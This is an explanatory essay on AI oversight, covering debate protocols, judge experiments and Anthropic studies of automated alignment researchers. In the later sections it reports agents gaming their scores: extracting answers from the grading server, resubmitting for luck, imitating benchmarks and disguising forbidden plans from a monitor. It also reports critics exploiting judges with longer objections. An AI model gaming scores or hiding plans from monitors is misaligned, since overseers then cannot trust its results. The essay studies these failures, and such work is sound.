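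Even if Friedman is right about all of this, an overseer can still rely on the proof. He describes what a mathematician needs in order to do mathematics well, but an overseer usually needs only a good reason to act as if the claim is true. The authority here is also unusual, because it consists of a published list of rules and some programs that anyone may try to break. Nobody expects goodwill from rules and programs, so relying on them doesn't involve the fuller kind of trust that Leike hopes we can place in an automated researcher.

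For alignment, though, a lack of understanding can be a practical problem. If a proof shows that one AI system is safe but nobody knows why, people learn nothing from it that helps with the next system, and they will need another proof.

### Which alignment claims could people state this exactly?

Con-leche is an alignment tool in a small way. An AI wrote it, it helps people check what an AI produced, and a theorem states exactly what it will never do. Other claims about the software surrounding an AI have a similar form. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification says, and later proofs showed that it isolates programs. People could try to prove that an AI agent's sandbox never opens a network connection, or that a monitoring system records every action before carrying it out. For modestly sized neural networks, researchers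 can prove that no small change to a given input will alter the network's answer.

Each of these theorems describes a mathematical model of a machine, so a proof about a sandbox can't rule out a faulty chip. The Trail of Bits bug shows how a fault just outside the verified part can spoil the result people see. Such proofs would still leave far fewer places to look for problems, and AI systems can now write them at a scale nobody could have afforded before.

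The claims that matter most in alignment are harder to state. Nobody has defined scheming as a property of a network's billions of weights, or what it would mean for a model to act as its users intend in situations they haven't thought of. An AI could propose a definition, but it might run to thousands of lines. People would then be in Buzzard's position with the finite simple groups, except that mathematicians already had strong reasons to believe the classification theorem, so failure to prove the Lean version would have pointed to a mistake in the definitions. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new AI model is safe. If the definition missed the dangerous cases, the proof would be easier to find, and the kernel would still accept it.

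Theorems about procedures for checking an AI fall between these extremes. Such a theorem can show that a procedure will lead to the right answer if the judge makes only certain kinds of mistake and the participants have certain abilities. Lean could check the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but people would have to run experiments to find out whether actual judges meet the assumptions.

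## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) proposed debate, the best-known procedure with theorems of this kind. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that made the most useful true statements. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

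The judge may know far less than either system. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge can rely on the outcome without following the whole argument.

### One path through a long argument

A judge who added one number a second, without a break, would need about twelve days to sum a list of 1,048,576 numbers. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, can do it almost at once. Alice states a total, and Bob says it is wrong.

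Alice now has to state a sum for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums must be wrong too, because two correct sums would give the correct total. Bob names the half whose sum it disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way. Every round halves the disputed part of the list, so after 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge looks up that number in the list. Alice wins if it matches the number Alice stated, and otherwise Bob wins.

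The judge has done 20 additions and read only one of the 1,048,576 numbers. If Alice was honest, every sum she gave was correct and Bob had no winning move. If she lied, Bob could trace the error to a single number that doesn't match the list. The judge accepts Alice's total because Bob had an incentive to expose an error and could not.

Debates in ordinary language should work similarly. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A full comparison would cover weather, beaches, prices and more, but the debate follows only the line of argument on which each side thinks it can win, and ends at something the judge can settle, such as how long the passport office takes.

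Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. As the judge, they used a classifier trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, six in all, and the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. The dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Alice faces the same constraint in the sum example, since each pair of sums must add up to the one Alice has already stated.

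### The theorem and what it assumes

To find out how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. By checking an answer someone else supplies, it can settle those in NP, the class Leike appealed to. Each further exchange of arguments extends the range of questions it can settle. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

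PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting exactly how many primes lie below a number with hundreds of digits. No judge could count them, but Alice can split the count into counts over smaller ranges, as it split the sum, until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

The result depends on several assumptions:

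- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes.
- The judge follows a fixed rule and never makes a mistake.
- The debaters really compete, so neither gains by letting the other's lie pass.
- Neither debater can fake the evidence that the judge finally looks at.

Under assumptions like these, the judge has to do very little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that work by the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to inspect. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

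Debate is related to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who cannot see any difference will guess right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Such a run gives the colour-blind person strong evidence that the colours differ, even though they still cannot see the difference.

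Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that in an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that nobody has such a description of human judgement, for instance of whether a contract's wording is clear. Shamir's theorem no longer holds if the computation can query a black box of this kind. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete, which makes debate attractive for tasks that depend on human judgement.

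### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example of the sum, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a case where he doesn't. For example, an argument might have 1,048,576 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. Each time he is asked which half contains it, Bob can only guess, and the chance that 20 guesses lead to the flaw is 1 in 1,048,576. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and rules for Alice. Even 10,000 debates about the same argument would have only about a 1% chance of exposing the flaw.

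The judge cannot solve this by siding with Bob. A dishonest Bob could claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear the same complaint about a sound argument as about a flawed one, and in both cases would find that every step they checked was correct.

Alice can produce such an argument on purpose. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but RSA encryption depends on such numbers being extremely hard to factor. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, since Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is far easier than factoring.

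They worry more about ordinary arguments, because people who took the dishonest side in their experiments built obfuscated arguments for every physics question the team was studying, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The liar picks a claim that would be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then repeats this with further claims. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has enough false premises to prove anything. Honest arguments were no easier to judge. The team mapped out two of them, each with about 30 steps and less than half of the argument expanded, and the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96% certainty.

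Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. Most later theoretical work is an attempt to meet one of these conditions or get around them.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, requires Alice to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. Because Bob can find the flaw by going through the steps, an honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

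People often disagree about a step, and the protocol allows for this. Suppose a researcher asks the AI to judge from published studies whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. When Alice excludes a study, it must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists. If Alice says 75% and Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

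The number of raters can still be large even though it does not grow. It depends on K, which measures how much a small change in people's judgements can alter the final answer. Even for K = 1, the published protocol's constants imply about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Anyone who wanted to use the protocol would have to reduce this number enormously.

Its other assumptions are also demanding. The AI must predict human judgements accurately at every step, and the average human judgement counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of step. Alice must also be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because an argument that is short when its steps are ones an AI can judge may become far too long for the AI to produce when a person must be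 able to judge each step.

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to splitting arguments into parts and deals with hidden flaws directly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob estimates the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

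Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice breaks that subclaim up in the same way, Bob will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice is rewarded only for predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and smaller errors bring smaller rewards, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

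The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice with the right kind of argument can win against any Bob. It also guarantees that against a dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low. "Comparable" is loose, because the computation Bob needs grows by a factor of eight with each additional subclaim in a round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone comes to about a billion, so Alice has to break claims into only a few parts at a time.

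The AI must also know the answer to every subclaim in an honest argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the whole. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A mathematical proof is much less stable. If it needs all of its q steps and each has a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong with probability up to qε. Prover-estimator debate then loses its advantage over writing out the whole argument, or rejects the proof even if it is correct. The protocol suits a review of medical evidence better than a long chain of deductions, for which a proof checker is available anyway.

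### When no debater is honest

All of these protocols need a debater who will argue for the truth. Two copies of one model might share a false belief or, as Yudkowsky fears, make a deal with each other. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that works without an honest debater. It restores the model to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human witness, so that the model has no memory of what the verifier has asked since.

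A single AI carries out the task, which may involve millions of human judgements, and works out an answer for each one. The verifier asks about one judgement, resets the AI to the moment just after it worked out its answers, and asks about another. The AI cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions, because each question looks to it like the first. The verifier compares a sample of the answers with real human judgements.

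This method works for tasks whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements changed. A false result for such a task requires many false judgements, so a random sample will probably include one. If at least 5% must be false, 60 random checks will miss them all less than 5% of the time. This is a precise version of Barnes and Christiano's robust argument. In a trial with up to 67 million judgements, the verifier needed a median of about 76. An image classifier supplied the judgements in place of people. The method uses no cryptography, so it does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. AI systems refuted one long-standing assumption of that kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026.

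The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as in a hidden file. Developers who want to use rewinding therefore need to be sure that the software isolating the AI works, and machine-checked proofs are better suited to that problem.

### True statements and careless judges

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a debater with an aim besides winning. For example, someone who argues correctly that a drug works might choose sound studies that also make a rival company look careless. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's probabilities need only be approximately right, so Alice can shade each one slightly up or down and still win. The paper shows that the information a debater conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An additional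 check for deviations that persist over several rounds limits this tactic but requires more work from the verifier.

The lasting influence of a debate is more of a problem for human judges, who can't choose to forget what they read, than for a program, which could keep the verdict and delete the transcript.

People also make mistakes, even on very easy checks, so adding checks to catch more false claims also causes more true ones to be rejected. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes these mistakes in its theory. One example is a claim about the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). A well-known random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time and needs far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. A false claim passes five such tests at most once in 32 attempts, and twenty tests at most about once in a million. But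 if the person wrongly rejects a correct product in 2% of tests, a true claim passes five tests 90% of the time and twenty tests only 67% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks is more reliable than one large check that takes the same effort, but they had to assume how hard each check is for a person. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of a longer argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

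### Early experiments with judges

Until recently, most experiments made the debaters stronger than the judge by withholding information from the judge. In a typical design, the judge answers questions about a long passage that only the debaters can read, though they can quote from it. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

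In 2022, very short debates of this type did not significantly help judges. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models as debaters, and judges did better still when the debaters were more persuasive. Judges did worse with more persuasive consultants, because they agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models as judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

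These comparisons make debate look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the experimenters assign the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply believes the consultant will be right only half the time. Second, a debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a hidden passage helps the judge find evidence, whereas people dealing with a very capable AI will often have its work in front of them and be unable to tell whether it is any good.

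### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Outside the laboratory, people generally know that the AI they are checking is right more often than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 participants, who each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that they knew was usually right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

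On their own, the participants were right about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, but this is not evidence of successful oversight, because they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference was not clear enough to show an overall benefit, though the arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong.

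Automation bias and confirmation bias could account for much of this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Such research may be much less useful as an independent check than people think.

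Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with simply deferring to the model. This seems right. Deference is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy, and it gets harder as models improve, because a judge who overrules a model that is right 99% of the time will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the remaining 1% may be the cases oversight is meant to catch.

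### What debate did for human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for human judges. The researchers analysed 507 human judgements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and hid nothing from the judges. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

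Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, but showed no real change among those who questioned a single consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). When several people read a debate and the researchers combined their votes, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy further.

So debate can move people away from false beliefs, which Irving and colleagues had feared might be impossible. But judges were right 57.6% of the time, and with only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time. Enough judgements at that accuracy can supply a useful training signal, but one is not enough to justify approving a dangerous system.

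Debaters can also exploit people's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches. The new versions were longer, relied on logical fallacies, used professional jargon or tried to make an early impression stick. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

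The result from Liu and colleagues is more a warning about judges than a measurement of debate. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, which debate relies on opponents to do. If trained debaters could respond to each other, the effect might be smaller, or both sides' rhetoric might improve.

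Another response is to have the AI systems cooperate instead of compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This removes much of the reward for rhetoric, but it may also weaken the incentive to expose the other side's mistakes.

### AI systems as judges

People cannot judge the millions of debates that training would require, so a weaker AI would judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help such judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of judges did not help. When copies of one model discussed a case, copies in the minority abandoned a correct view more often than they corrected a false one. Panels of different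 models did better, as one would expect from judges whose errors are less alike.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. One model solved programming or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver. In the other two it made no difference. The successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and developers could test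 for both conditions before relying on a judge.

Training is a harder test than a single debate, because a model in training has thousands of chances to find wrong answers that its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic. This result is more important, because on a task without clear correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

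The critic had to keep its objections to at most 150 words. In earlier runs without this limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see the problem and fix it because they had the right answers to compare with. Where there are no such answers, developers might mistake a critic that exploits the judge for a good one, because it wins nearly every debate.

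### What the judge still has to understand

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes the hope that debate ends in a context "in which the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The theorems guarantee less. At the end of the debate about the sum, the judge understands the rules and one number. They have good reason to believe the total but have not learned why it is correct.

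The regress ends in two things a person can grasp without understanding the subject: the rules of the protocol and the final step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last disputed point concerns "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either can still see whether a conclusion follows from the premises that both debaters accept. In many disputes, the final step will be harder to judge. Whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is also a single step, but a judge who knows no statistics may get it wrong, and Saunders's judges often disagreed about single steps.

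In the example of the sum, the rules are easy to grasp and a few sentences explain why they work. In prover-estimator debate, the judge could learn the rules without understanding why they favour the truth, because the proof uses advanced machine-learning theory. A faulty definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem of an early preprint. Three researchers who are now among the authors found and corrected the error. A judge relying on the preprint would not have noticed it, because the debates would still have produced verdicts.

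A proof checker can guard against such errors. The 2023 authors formalised their theorem about varying human judgements in Lean, mainly to learn the language, and they advise readers who are unsure of a constant to trust the Lean version. A judge who cannot follow the theorem can rely on it for much the same reasons that people rely on the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But that proof assumes nothing about the people who rely on it, whereas the debate theorem assumes that human judgements of single steps are right on average. This makes the judge part of the trusted base. Lean can confirm what follows from the assumption, but not whether it is true of a particular judge facing a particular debater. So a judge may rely on a theorem they can't follow only if they, or someone advising them, understand what the theorem requires of judges and have evidence that this judge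 meets the requirement.

Researchers can get some of that evidence by holding debates about questions with known answers. The accuracy they measure may not hold for a more persuasive system, which may find weaknesses that the tested debaters missed. Adding judges helps less when the judges share a bias. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they all prefer the longer speech, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

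## AI agents that invent alignment methods: two Anthropic experiments

In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model trains on examples labeled by a weaker overseer. Some of the labels are wrong, and researchers hope the model will learn the task without learning the mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways of doing this, and later had them look for ways to correct deception and other faults in AI models. The agents tried far more methods than people could have examined one by one. People relied on the best methods mainly because those methods did well on tests with known answers.

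### A student that outperforms its teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from the first year of OpenAI's superalignment team, studied whether people could supervise a model much more capable than themselves. No such model existed, so in the experiment a small model stood in for the people and a large one for the superhuman model.

The researchers first train the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They then train the large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done with a perfect teacher. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, compares the three results:

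PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels, it has gained 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the large model did only as well as the teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it does after training on correct answers.

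A large student model can beat the teacher whose labels it learns from because it has already learned a great deal from reading text and mostly needs the labels to identify the task people want done. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that teacher and student may have learned different things. That would explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%.

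Burns and colleagues got mixed results. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a far weaker model taught it. Encouraging the student during training to stand by its own confident answers raised recovery with the weakest teacher from about 25% to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a central step in training real assistants.

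Students with much weaker teachers also tended to improve at first and then get worse, as they began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping the training at the right moment helped, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Leike, who had worked on the 2023 paper, was a co-author. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, small enough for quick experiments. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

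Each agent had its own sandbox, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum. When an agent submitted a set of predictions, a remote server compared them with the correct answers and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

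Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 90%, as in the example above, the researchers would have raised the student's accuracy to about 67% and the agents would have raised it to about 89%.

That is a large difference, but the comparison favored the agents. Two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week, and these two were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and trying hundreds of variants on the same test questions will produce some that do well partly by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set part of the search.

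Results on fresh data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 when the researchers applied it to judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 for judging code. The code score is still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. This method depended heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

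The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of example, then uses the student's own judgments to correct doubtful labels. Sonnet 4's judgments, as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct much, and the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the researchers have apparently not run this test on the method that scored 0.97.

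### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to choose that answer, ignoring the teacher. On the code data, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also grouped programs by which AI model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs.

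Another trick was to extract answers from the server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed its answer to a single question and submitted again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Other agents trained a model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

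None of the researchers had foreseen the agents' tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit were as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected the cheating and disqualified the entries.

The researchers made some of the mathematics and code test questions harder than the training questions, a standard way to check whether a method has learned something general. Several shortcuts still worked on the harder questions, because both sets contained the same accidental patterns. A person who reads that a method always picks the most common answer can tell that it learns nothing from the teacher, but can't tell this from its score.

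### Surprising methods and unreadable ones

Wen and colleagues use the phrase "alien science" for discoveries that people would not have made and might be unable to verify. They give Overlap Density, one of the agents' methods, as an example of an alien idea. A language model represents each text internally as a point in a space, with similar texts close together. The method checks whether the teacher's label for an example agrees with the labels of its neighbours in the student's space, and combines this with three similar measures to score the example. It then trains the student only on the best-scoring half of the examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75.

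People might never have thought of this method, but they can follow it once someone explains it. According to the paper, the same is true of all the agents' methods so far, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Christiano's optimism about checking research.

Wen and colleagues do not expect the agents' methods to stay understandable. If training rewards agents only for results, nothing keeps their methods simple enough for people to follow, and science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", which means making changes and keeping whichever ones raise the score. They suggest training the agents to be legible as well. But a method that people can't follow might still score 0.97, and the researchers could no longer spot a problem the way they spotted the most-common-answer trick.

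People chose the study's problem, built the score, worked out which high scores were fraudulent, and chose the research directions. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, understated this contribution when it called choosing the research directions people's only meaningful role.

### Ten faults and a harder set of tests

The second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. It used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about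 half an hour and received a score.

The score for each fault combined results from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or situations. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 40%, and leaving any benchmark unimproved gives zero.

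A single benchmark turned out to be a poor guide. When agents working on hidden instructions could see their score on only one benchmark, their method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two others meant to measure the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

The agents handed in a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer discover answers by changing one prediction at a time. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault in files that the operating system prevented the agents from reading. They rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

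The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues say their check on general abilities can rule out a collapse but cannot show that nothing changed. With only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. They report that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, which is a stronger claim than this check supports.

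In a separate run on a larger model, agents tried to correct ten faults at once. The highest-scoring entry closed more than twice as much of the gap as the eventual winner, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had expected this problem and measured it. Otherwise, they would have chosen the worse model based on its score.

### The comparison with human researchers

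Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to write up an idea for correcting one of seven faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150.

However, the people never saw how their ideas performed. The researchers implemented and scored each idea as written, while the agents could learn from around 150 attempts per fault. For three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Failing on the first try is normal in machine learning, and because the score is a geometric mean, an idea that makes progress on only two of the three benchmarks scores zero. The agents' result is also the highest of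 many noisy measurements, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But this compares the best method from each long search with the average of single human attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

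In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. So the role that Import AI thought was left to people may already be unnecessary, at least when a good score exists and the literature offers many ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

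### Papers frozen before the results

The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten faults. Nobody could rerun them all, so Chen and colleagues required a record that people could read. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its reasoning, related work, data and training procedure. The system froze the paper before any result came in and published it unchanged beside the score. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason, since it is easy to invent a convincing explanation for a result after seeing it.

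A paper helps only if it describes what the agent did, so one monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. Another monitor read the code and checked that the method did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Any later change to the code required new approval.

After each run, another monitor reviewed the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that would review it. Some cases fell into more than one group. One lucky resubmission ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, but none of the methods the researchers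 reported came from these 39 cases.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its reasoning when it plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

### A monitor that is the same model

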